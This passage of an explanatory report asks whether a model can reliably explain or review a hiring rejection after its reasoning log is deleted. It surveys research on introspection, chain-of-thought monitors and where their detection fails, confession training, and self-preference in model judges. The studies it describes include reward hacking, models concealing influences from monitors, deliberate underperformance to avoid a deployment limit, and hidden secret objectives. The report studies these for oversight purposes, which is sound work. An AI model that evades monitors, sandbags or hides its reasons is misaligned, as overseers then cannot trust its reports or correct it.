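Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested whether models name the cause of an answer when asked in a separate turn. The test used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each question followed a sentence attributing a wrong answer to a domain expert. Each model also answered the questions without this cue, so the difference between the two runs measures the cue's effect.

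The models then had to complete a sentence explaining why they had chosen the option the expert named, even when they had chosen a different one. The explanations stopped after 48 tokens.

| Model | Rise in choosing the named option (points) | Explanations that credited the cue | Same, where the model had followed the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75% | 1.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43% | 0.53% |
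| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43% | 3.12% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 | 1.37% | Not given |

The last column is closest to the officer's situation because it leaves out answers the models never gave. Qwen3-8B also looks less candid in that column. Its explanations mentioned the expert 16.7% of the time when it had resisted the cue, but only 3.12% of the time when it had followed the cue.

A keyword search produced the first count of mentions. Eftekharizadeh then read every hit to remove false ones, and screened the remaining explanations for mentions the search had missed, finding only eight in 8,464 explanations. Seven of the eight had reached the 48-token limit just before the keyword, so the model might have credited the cue more often in longer explanations.

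The models could have succeeded without remembering anything, because the cue was still in the prompt when they explained themselves. The Qwen models also had their thinking mode switched off, so they had no earlier reasoning to lose. An outsider who read the prompt could have guessed that the expert's opinion had influenced the answer. The officer's model has a harder task, since the cause may not appear in the documents she pastes in. However, the models tested are small, and asking them to complete a sentence beginning with "Because" may encourage them to argue for the option rather than explain how they reached it.

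#### Looking inside the explaining run

A model could use the cue while writing its explanation without mentioning it. To look for this, Eftekharizadeh examined the models' activations in three ways, each with a control for effects unrelated to which option the cue named.

The first method involves disabling or replacing parts of the network one at a time to find those that carry the cue's effect. In earlier work with a different cue, 24 of the 476 parts of Qwen3-1.7B accounted for 91% of the cue's effect on the answer, so the method can find a strong effect. In the explaining run, the signal was too weak. The most important parts had 1.85 times the effect of comparable random ones, below the planned minimum of 2.0, and a separate check of the signal's strength also failed.

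The second method copies activations from the answering run into the explaining run. The results use a scale that compares this change with a real change of cue:

Δ = shift in the explanation's next word caused by the edit ÷ shift caused by changing the cue itself

The shift, Δ, is a change in the probabilities of the possible next words. Activations from a run with the original cue gave a Δ of 0.194, and activations from a run whose cue named another option gave 0.189. Because these values are so close, the first is little evidence that the activations carried the cue into the explanation. Most of the effect came from copying activations into the wrong positions. After a correction, the difference between the two cues was −0.0017, with a confidence interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

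The last method is to find a pattern in the activations at the end of the question that identifies which option the cue named. Depending on the model, this pattern accounted for 93.8% to 97.2% of the variation in how the activations changed when the cue named a different option, so the activations clearly contained that information. Eftekharizadeh then erased the pattern, or replaced it with the one for another option, and checked whether the explanation's next word changed.

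Erasing the pattern from Llama-3.2-3B had the largest effect, a Δ of 0.0028, or 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. As a control, the same procedure produced a pattern from scrambled labels, which contained no information about the cue. Erasing the control pattern produced 61% to 76% of that effect, but the plan required a share reliably below half. Qwen3-1.7B showed no measurable effect, and the effect in Qwen3-8B was about 0.0001. Llama-3.2-1B passed the test when the pattern was replaced with the one for another option, with a Δ of 0.00047. But those edits were about three times as large as the edits in the scrambled control, which could explain the result.

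Eftekharizadeh concludes that these tests did not establish that the models used the cue, which is weaker than concluding that they didn't use it. For example, the methods would miss a route that depended on several positions at once. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer, so even a clear positive result could have reflected that agreement. The distinction makes little practical difference to the officer, because a cause that affects the explanation without appearing in it is still missing from what she reads.

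### Predicting its own behaviour

A model with no memory of a decision might still predict its own behaviour better than other models can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found early evidence for this. They trained models on 30,000 questions about their own behaviour, such as what the second character of their response to a given prompt would be. They trained other models on the same facts about the first models, then tested both on new kinds of prompt.

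Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama 3.1 70B was right about itself 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time, while Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. When Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions partly changed too. The predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although the researchers had not trained it on questions about the new behaviour.

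The advantage was narrow. Before the special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common response. Even afterwards, they could not predict properties of longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally simulating the first words of its response and then working out the property. A rejection that follows two pages of reasoning would be hard to simulate this way.

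The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a user could sway their answer by asking "Are you sure?", a question closer to the officer's. Llama predicted its own changes of answer with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

A model may not need introspection to predict itself better than other models do. It will tend to predict similar models well, and no model is more similar to it than itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this in 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used the probabilities each model assigned to words to determine which of two sentences it rated more probable, and also asked it which was better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-twin, such as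 a copy trained from a different random starting point.

Similar models predicted each other better than dissimilar ones, but a model predicted itself no better than a near-twin did. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result. The near-twins are an important control that Binder and colleagues lacked. The two studies don't contradict each other, though, because Song, Mahowald and Hu didn't train their models to predict themselves, and they accept that larger commercial models might do better.

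Song, Lederman and colleagues found a similar result for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Models could seem to know their own temperature, but they judged it no better than another model's. *In-Context Neurofeedback* notes that a different model with the same prompt and text could also infer it. The apparent self-knowledge could come from reading the output, which the officer's model would also have to do.

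### Disowning words it did not choose

The best evidence for something like memory comes from Lindsey (2026) at Anthropic. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, he showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Before a model could respond, he filled in its answer with a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that word, and the models usually answered that it was an accident.

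A model could disown the planted word by rereading the sentence and noticing that "bread" was an odd response. To find out whether the model also consulted its earlier activations, Lindsey added the activation pattern for "bread" while the model read the sentence, before the planted word appeared. The model then disowned the word less often, and sometimes invented a reason why it had come to mind. The pattern for an unrelated word had less effect, and adding the "bread" pattern after the planted word did not make the model disown it less often. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. This suggests that these models compared the word with what they had been about to say, using calculations stored from earlier in the conversation.

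This is real evidence of access to a past internal state, but the access is patchy. In another test, Lindsey planted a concept in the model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything. Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, with no false alarms in 100 trials where no concept was planted. He says failure is the norm and suspects that separate, narrow mechanisms produce the different results. According to Eftekharizadeh, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), earlier positive findings on introspection did not survive stricter controls. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) still treats privileged access as an open question.

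Removing the reasoning would undermine this ability even if it were reliable. In the payroll conversation, the activations just before the paragraph originally came from the end of the two pages of working. Without the working, they come from the instructions and the application. A model that checked whether it had meant to reject the applicant would then be comparing the rejection with its first inclination. If the working had changed that inclination, the check could lead the model to disown a decision it had made. Lindsey did not test this case, but it follows from the way attention works.

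By Lindsey's definition, a model in a fresh session can't introspect on the original run. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if the internal state influences it directly, not through text the model has already produced. In the officer's session, that text is the only link to the original run. A more capable model might be better at reading its stored activations, but those from the original run no longer exist.

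### People who explain choices they did not make

People also give confident and mistaken accounts of their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the right. They credited the quality of the stockings and denied that position had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices using general beliefs about what would be a sensible reason, so an observer could produce much the same explanation. This closely parallels Mayne and colleagues' finding that another model's explanation was almost as useful as the original.

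Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most participants didn't notice, and many explained why they preferred the face in front of them, occasionally citing a feature that the face they had actually chosen did not have. This effect became known as choice blindness.

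The Claude models did better than these participants in one respect, since they usually disowned the planted word. But a random word is easier to spot than a swap between two similar faces. A fairer comparison would plant a plausible rejection written by somebody else.

The human studies show that people who make a choice can't always explain it correctly, but the officer's model is in a worse position than the shoppers. Making a choice changes a person's brain, so the shoppers may have kept some trace of what happened, even if they could not report it accurately. The model has no such trace in a fresh session.

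A model also has advantages over a shopper, because a company can save the model's deliberation as text and run the model again from the same starting point with no memory of the first attempt. Models and people may also make similar mistakes for different reasons. Lindsey points out that models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, so they can imitate the form of a self-report without examining anything.

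### What being the same model adds

Once the reasoning is gone, the officer can still use the same model to learn how it tends to decide. Another company's model might treat career breaks quite differently, so it would be a poor substitute. But the officer learns about those tendencies by rerunning the screening with the original instructions and settings, not by asking the model why it rejected the applicant. Binder and colleagues make the same point about their own tasks, where anyone who wanted to know what a model would do could simply run it.

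Suppose the model rejects the application in 70 of 100 new runs, but in only 40 of 100 when the officer removes the career break. If the break never helps the applicant, it was decisive in 30 of the 70 rejections:

chance that the break was decisive = (0.70 − 0.40) ÷ 0.70 ≈ 43%

The officer would have good evidence that this model penalises career breaks. But she still could not tell, even by asking the model, whether the rejection in her file was one of the 30 or one of the other 40. The lost reasoning might have helped her find out.

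The same tendencies can also bias the review. If the career break made a rejection seem reasonable to the model the first time, it may do so again when the officer asks whether the rejection was fair. She can use the model's answer as a suggestion about what to vary in the new runs, but a different model given the same documents could offer that too.

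## What a reviewer gains from reading the earlier reasoning

Suppose the company had logged the two pages of reasoning and the officer could give them to the reviewer. If the model had written that the career break was a worry, the officer would have evidence that no later explanation could reliably supply. If the pages did not mention the break, their value would depend on how often models write down the factors that sway them.

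### Reviewers with and without the reasoning

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, distinguishes three kinds of automated reviewer, or monitor. An action-only monitor sees the inputs, the outputs and any tool use. A CoT-only monitor sees the inputs and the chain of thought. A full-context monitor sees all of these. The officer's reviewer in the fresh session was close to an action-only monitor, and giving it the log would make it a full-context one.

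Baker and colleagues (2025) made an early comparison using coding models that sometimes engaged in reward hacking, exploiting flaws in the scoring of their work instead of solving the task. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) reports that monitors that read the models' reasoning detected this better than monitors that saw only their actions. In Young's experiment, the reasoning mentioned the misleading hint more than twice as often as the visible answer did.

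Guan and colleagues (2025), in OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, built a broader set of tests. In some, the researchers change the input and the monitor must judge whether the change influenced the model. In others, it looks for the necessary solution steps in the reasoning, or for signs that the output has a property such as reward hacking. They score monitors with a measure called g-mean²:

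g-mean² = share of affected cases flagged × share of unaffected cases passed

A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that approves everything scores 0. The lenient reviewer in the earlier calculation refused 10% of swayed rejections and approved 95% of fair ones, so it would score about 0.1. The stricter one would score 0.57. Guan and colleagues report an overall score of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for frontier reasoning models and find that longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor.

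A high score does not prove that the reasoning was what helped, because a monitor can sometimes guess correctly from the input. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) therefore defines the gain as a difference:

uplift = accuracy with the prompt and the reasoning − accuracy with the prompt alone

The officer's baseline should also include the paragraph of reasons, since she already has it. The same work shows that successful monitoring depends on I(Z;O|X), which measures how much the reasoning (Z) reveals about the output (O) to somebody who already knows the prompt (X). If the model would have written much the same two-page log whether it accepted or rejected the applicant, this quantity would be close to zero and the log would be of little use.

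### Influences that nobody told the model to hide

Many tests of monitors instruct a model to do something secretly, but nobody instructed the payroll model to do that, so Duzan and Cooper Stickland's experiment is closer to its situation. They gave seven reasoning models a task, then repeated it with an irrelevant detail that pushed towards a different answer, such as a poet being vegan or an essay's author being the grader's boss. In a matched version, the user told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so.

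The monitor, based on GPT-5, then assessed whether the detail had influenced the model. It received the reasoning and the detail to look for, but not the model's answer without that detail. Its assessments agreed with those of human readers in 88.3% of 120 cases. The table covers only cases in which the detail had changed the model's behaviour, except for the last column, which also accounts for false alarms.

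| Task | Detected, detail mentioned in passing | Detected, model told to use and conceal it | g-mean², detail mentioned in passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as between two flights | 16% | 62% | 0.16 |
| Ratings of essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 57% | 68% | 0.49 |
| Hard multiple-choice questions after examples with a pattern in the answers | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | 60% | 0.18 |
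| Choice of software library | 93% | 94% | 0.81 |

Telling the models to conceal an influence often made it easier to find, because they discussed the instruction in their reasoning. A detail mentioned in passing left less evidence, except in the coding task, where the models usually discussed it openly.

In the hiring ratings, the monitor detected 46% of the influences. This fell to 9% when the researchers added an instruction that a careful employer might well use, to focus on substance and ignore extraneous context. Across the rating tasks, much of the drop came from reasoning that mentioned the detail and then dismissed it. The officer could at least see from the log that the model had noticed the career break, but, as with Grok's loan decisions, she would not know whether the disclaimer was accurate.

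Suppose a reviewer detected swayed rejections at these rates and wrongly refused 5% of the fair ones. In the earlier example, the name had swayed 200 of 1,000 rejections. With a 46% detection rate, 12.4% of the rejections the reviewer approved would have been swayed by the name, down from 20% before review. With a 9% rate, the share would fall only to 19.3%, about what the lenient reviewer achieved from the paragraph alone.

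Detection improves when a model has to write down its steps to act on the detail. Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested this by replacing a plain statement that an airline's parent company had broken wage laws with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. One fact linked the airline to an operator, another linked the operator to a contractor, and so on until the last, which mentioned the violation. For the everyday choices they could rewrite this way, detection rose from 12% to 51%. Most models needed chains of six links before they had to reason in writing, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 needed 15. A model can recognise a career break as soon as it reads the application, without working through such a chain.

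These rates are for one kind of monitor, and a better one might find more. For the Claude models, the monitor had only a summary of the reasoning, as most outside auditors would.

### Answers settled before the reasoning

Even a complete log could mislead the officer if the model had chosen its answer before writing the log. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such early decisions in five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered two-choice questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

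The researchers recorded each model's activations at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". Using 500 questions per task, they found the direction in which the activations differed between questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and those it went on to answer "no":

w = average activations before "yes" − average activations before "no"

They then scored each of 500 new questions by how closely its activations pointed in direction w. The table shows how well these scores separated the two answers, measured by AUROC averaged over the five models.

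| Task | AUROC before any reasoning | Gain in accuracy from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 |
| Judging statements about sport | 0.910 | 9.4 |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 |

On the first two tasks, the activations almost completely revealed the answer before the models wrote any reasoning, and the reasoning barely improved accuracy. Answers on the logical deduction task were harder to predict, which suggests the models worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

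A pattern that predicts an answer need not cause it, so Cox and colleagues also tried steering. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a multiple of w to its activations at every token it generated, to push the model towards the wrong answer. This often changed the answer, and more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction did. Sometimes the model invented a fact to support its new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other times it stated true facts and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

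A reviewer could catch both of those faults by reading carefully. In hiring, a model can more easily justify a decision it has already made, because once it has decided to reject a candidate, it can give a real shortcoming more weight without saying anything false.

The early answer is not always final. When the researchers substituted flawed reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. But replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need it. The steering results are also ambiguous, because the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, which may have partly changed those words directly. In the one model trained to reason at length, the researchers had some success in reading the answer early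 but little in steering it, so the results are a weak guide to current commercial models.

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a related pattern in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured a model's initial belief by the probabilities it gave each possible answer before reasoning. On common-sense questions, when Mistral-7B started with a strong belief, it tended to write shorter reasoning that supported the belief and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the alternatives. These are correlations, but if the two pages never consider a case for the applicant, the officer has some reason to suspect that the model decided early.

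### Less informative reasoning in newer models

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) proposes two requirements for useful reasoning. Legibility means that a person can follow it, and coverage means that it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several frontier models did well on both in the paper's tests. But coverage doesn't guarantee that the reasoning includes everything that influenced the output. The two pages could omit the career break and still contain everything a person needs to reach the rejection, because the applicant's other shortcomings might be enough to justify it.

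More recent evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitors. OpenAI also says Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often overall, so the decline in monitorability doesn't mean that the model behaves worse. But a reviewer who finds nothing incriminating in its reasoning can be less confident that it did nothing wrong.

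The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Astra solves competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. AISI estimated that the problem length at which a model succeeds half the time was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that test contamination might have inflated Astra's figure. A model that can reason more without writing it down can also leave more out of the log. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice and made no claim about its overall monitorability.

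AISI also found that Astra writes in a compressed style and uses more unclear phrases than earlier models, though its reasoning is still generally understandable. Outside auditors may not even receive many of the reasoning summaries. During AISI's tests, the interface failed to provide up to 80% of them in long simulated cyber tasks.

Design choices could make models' reasoning even harder to monitor. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through some layers repeatedly before producing the next token. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people can't read any of a model's reasoning steps.

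Training may reverse some of the loss. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for writing reasoning that carried more information about their output (a higher I(Z;O|X)). This restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models with degraded reasoning. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

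### Asking the model for a confession

Another approach is to train the model to report its own faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) announced an experiment by Joglekar and colleagues with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model has answered, a system message asks it for a separate report, called a confession, with three parts:

- a list of all the explicit and implicit instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have satisfied
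- an assessment of whether the answer satisfied each one
- a list of uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls

During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer. If the model being trained cheats on a test and admits it, it keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives another for the admission.

In the follow-up *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect this to produce honest reports even if the scoring model is easy to fool. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick passes them 50% of the time, so training favours the trick. A lie in the confession might also succeed 50% of the time, but an honest admission is easy to write and verify. Honesty earns the higher reward as long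 as the scoring model accepts honest admissions more than half the time.

An experiment with a scoring model that was bad at counting supports this argument. The model being trained had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence. It learned to put the required number, such as "(12)", after sentences with a different number of words. As training went on, the scoring model became worse at spotting these failures, but the confessions became more accurate and eventually covered nearly all of them.

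#### Error rates and the effect of training

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the average probability that the model broke an instruction and did not confess was 4.4%. This is a share of all answers, whereas the false approval rate is a share of only the answers that broke an instruction. If the model had broken instructions in 40% of cases, for example, the false approval rate would be 4.4 ÷ 40, or 11%.

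Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even before this training it usually reported good behaviour or did not mention the fault in question. When the model had behaved badly, it had often said it was unsure before training, but afterwards it was more likely to state that it had failed an objective.

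Results on one test appeared to get worse after training. In that test, the model had learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. Many of the trained model's apparent failures to confess were borderline cases in which it admitted the wrong answers but did not say it had given them to stay below the limit. From a confession like this, the officer could learn that the rejection was faulty but not that the career break had caused it.

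#### Confessions compared with the reasoning

In tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, Barak and colleagues also gave monitors the confession, either instead of the reasoning or alongside it. When monitors had to judge whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, those with the confession often did worse than those with the reasoning, although confessions improved the score in some cases. The researchers point out that these tests are a poor match for confessions, which concern broken instructions, but the officer does want to know about influence.

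The fixed structure of a confession is another disadvantage, because the model may answer everything on its list honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The officer reading the reasoning might come across a remark about the career break without looking for it.

#### Confessions about answers produced without reasoning

OpenAI reports that confessions still work when the model answered without any chain of thought, and suggests they may therefore not depend on legible reasoning. If so, they might also help a reviewer that can no longer see its earlier reasoning.

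The result gives only limited support to that hope. When a model answers without written reasoning, no text is missing between the question and the confession. But in the officer's case, the model wrote two pages of reasoning that influenced the rejection, and the software then removed them. A fair test would let a model reason, delete the reasoning, and check whether the model's confession still included what the deleted reasoning had contained.

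Many of the faults in these tests are also visible in the answer. In OpenAI's example, a letter from a chef was supposed to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words. In its confession, the model reported that the first sentence did not have 12 words, which any reader could have found by counting.

Barak and colleagues suggest that a confessing model may have an advantage over an outsider because it has the same weights and can use the activations from its original answer. They have not yet measured this advantage, and they ask whether a model's confessions are more accurate for on-policy conversations, which it generated itself, than for off-policy ones. If the accuracy is the same for both, rereading the conversation would explain the results as well as privileged access does. A fresh session would lack the original activations, but a model questioned right after its own answer may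 judge it more leniently.

#### Mistakes the model does not recognise

OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. The model seldom tried to mislead anyone, but this is less reassuring for audits, because a reward for honesty encourages a model to report what it knows. If a model hasn't noticed that a career break influenced it, it can honestly leave that out of its confession.

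Confession training doesn't require anyone to know whether the answer broke a rule, so it is easy to use on ordinary tasks. But the scoring model must judge the confession from the available evidence, and it may miss the same unstated factors as the confessing model.

### Training a model to admit factual errors

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a simpler method. They wrote 385 school-level questions and trained GPT-4.1 on two short conversations for each. In one, the model gave the right answer and confirmed it was true, and in the other, it gave a wrong answer and admitted it was false.

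They then tested the model on four longer tasks, such as planning a trip or tutoring a user. In half the runs, the model also had a secret objective, such as sharing the user's location, and orders not to reveal it. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether it had hidden goals. They scored the replies with F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of admissions that were true, and recall is the share of secret objectives that the model admitted. The trained model scored 0.98, and the original model scored 0 because it never admitted anything. False admissions occurred in at most 1% of cases. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details of the secret objective from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the original model.

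Training on trivial errors therefore made the model much more likely to disclose something different, its secret objective. However, that objective was in its instructions, which were still in its context during questioning. Li and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the model had received the objective, whether or not it had carried it out. The model only had to report what it could still read, whereas the payroll model would have to recognise an influence that nobody had written down.

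Li and colleagues trained the model on both the wrong answers and the admissions, so their results don't show the effect of training on the admissions alone.

Confessions may also improve without the model becoming more honest. A model that learns to check its answer against a longer list of requirements will report more faults, even if it never concealed any before. Such thoroughness could explain why Barak and colleagues saw reports change from uncertain to definite. OpenAI describes its work as a small proof of concept with imperfect accuracy. A more thorough report is useful to an auditor whatever the reason for it, but only greater honesty would help with faults that a model knows about and would otherwise hide.

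### What the two pages could settle

The log would be most useful to the officer if the model had written down an improper reason. The log could also show that the paragraph misrepresents the reasoning, for example by presenting a guess as a firm conclusion or leaving out a doubt. A reader can find such mismatches without knowing anything about the model's activations.

If a career break made three years of experience seem less adequate to the model, the log would not reveal this unless the model wrote about the connection. The log also would not reliably show whether the model had decided to reject the candidate from the start, or whether it was true that the break was irrelevant if the model said so. A confession could add only faults that the model recognised but had not discussed.

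If the two pages contain nothing improper, they give the officer somewhat better evidence than the paragraph did, especially if this model usually writes down what influences it. She could check whether it does by giving it altered applications, in a test like the one Arcuschin and colleagues ran.

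## Whether models judge their own work more gently

Even with the two pages of reasoning in front of it, a reviewer might excuse what it finds there because the rejection was its own. The officer therefore needs to know whether such leniency exists and what brings it on. Researchers have studied three effects that are easy to confuse:

- **Self-recognition** is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by other authors.
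- **Self-preference** is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs above others' outputs of equal quality.
- **Self-attribution bias** is a judge's tendency to rate the same output more favourably when the prompt presents it as the judge's own.

The officer could test for all three. For self-recognition, she would show the model its paragraph next to another model's and ask which one it wrote. For self-preference, she would make sure the two paragraphs were equally good and ask which was better. For self-attribution bias, she would need only one paragraph, shown once as text from the user and once as the model's own earlier message.

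A model can show one of these effects without the others. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, point out that a model may favour a certain style and write in it, as a person might imitate an admired author. It would then prefer its own paragraphs without recognising them as its own, and would rate anyone else's writing in that style just as highly.

### Early evidence from news summaries

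In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets. Each model summarised the articles, then compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. One prompt asked which summary it preferred, and another asked which it had written. The researchers asked every question with the summaries in both orders and averaged the results, because models often favour an option for its position. When the order changed, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of pairs and Llama 2 in 89%, so Llama 2's choices had little to do with the summaries themselves.

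GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It also gave its own summaries an average preference score of 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail, on a scale where 0.5 is neutral. People also preferred GPT-4's summaries, but only by 57% to 43% over GPT-3.5's and 63% to 37% over Llama 2's. The comparison is rough because GPT-4's scores also include pairs where a person wrote the other summary.

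Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After GPT-3.5 was trained on 500 examples from XSUM, its recognition score on that collection rose from 0.54 to 0.90, and its preference for its own summaries rose from 0.58 to 0.90. Across many such runs, preference increased linearly with recognition, which the researchers took as initial evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognise it.

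They also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary, and found that these models' recognition and preference scores fell on the same line. They regard this as evidence that the correlation is not a side effect of training, but it could also suggest that it is. GPT-3.5 trained on length scored 0.17 for recognition and 0.19 for preference on CNN/DailyMail. A model that has learned to pick by length may keep doing so whether it is asked which summary it wrote or which it prefers. If it gives the same answer to both questions, the two scores will move together even if recognition has no effect on preference.

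It was also harder for a model to recognize its own writing when it saw only one text and had nothing to compare it to, which is the situation closest to the officer's. GPT-4's average confidence that a summary was its own stayed below 0.2 for every source, including GPT-4 itself.

#### Familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a cause that doesn't require recognition. According to the summary by Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, they found that models give higher scores to text with low perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

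perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave token i based on the tokens before it. The perplexity is 2 if the model gave every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gave every token one tenth. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it gives a high probability, so its own text usually has a low perplexity for it.

If familiarity causes the leniency, the officer can't remove it by hiding who wrote the paragraph, and a label naming an author should make no difference, because neither changes the wording. The reviewer would also be lenient towards a different model that wrote in a similar way.

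### Poor judgement that looks like preference

A judge that votes for its own answer may be right, because that answer may be better. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that they had not controlled for the true quality of the summaries. Later researchers dealt with this by counting only a judge's votes for its own answers that were in fact worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, identified a further problem. A model that answered a question badly probably found it hard, so it may also be guessing when it judges the answers.

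Suppose a judge compares its answers with a competitor's on 100 questions, and its own answer is better on 70 of them. It votes for itself on 63 of those 70 and on 15 of the remaining 30. It has therefore voted for itself 78 times instead of 70:

excess votes = unearned votes − missed votes = 15 − 7 = 8

The 15 unearned votes look like favouritism. To find out whether they are, Roytburg and colleagues replace the judge's own bad answer with a bad answer to the same question from a third model, and have the judge vote again. They define self-preference as the difference:

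self-preference = chance of a vote for its own worse answer − chance of a vote for another model's worse answer

If the judge votes for the third model's worse answers on 13 of the 30 questions, then only 2 of the 15 unearned votes suggest self-preference. The other 13 occur because the judge can't tell good answers from bad ones on these questions.

Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiments of four earlier studies in this way, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, poor judgement accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Only 51% of the earlier results remained statistically significant, and 44% of the experiments showed no self-preference or the opposite. The size of the correction varied widely, as these examples show.

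| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Difference from votes for another model's worse answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| GPT-4 | XSUM summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Following instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 |

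The first two rows repeat the set-up of Panickssery and colleagues. When GPT-4's own summary was the worse one, it still voted for it about half the time. The difference implies that it voted for another model's worse summary about two thirds of the time, so on this evidence it was harder on itself than on others. The rows use only 59 and 104 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which ones were worse, so they cast doubt on the original finding but don't disprove it.

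The effect remained after the correction in some models, more often in larger ones. Asking the judges to reason step by step before voting reduced it in some cases and increased it in others, especially for the Qwen models. Roytburg and colleagues don't claim that all of the remaining effect is self-preference. For example, two answers may be wrong in different ways, and a judge could have a good reason to find one more convincing.

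#### Equally good answers

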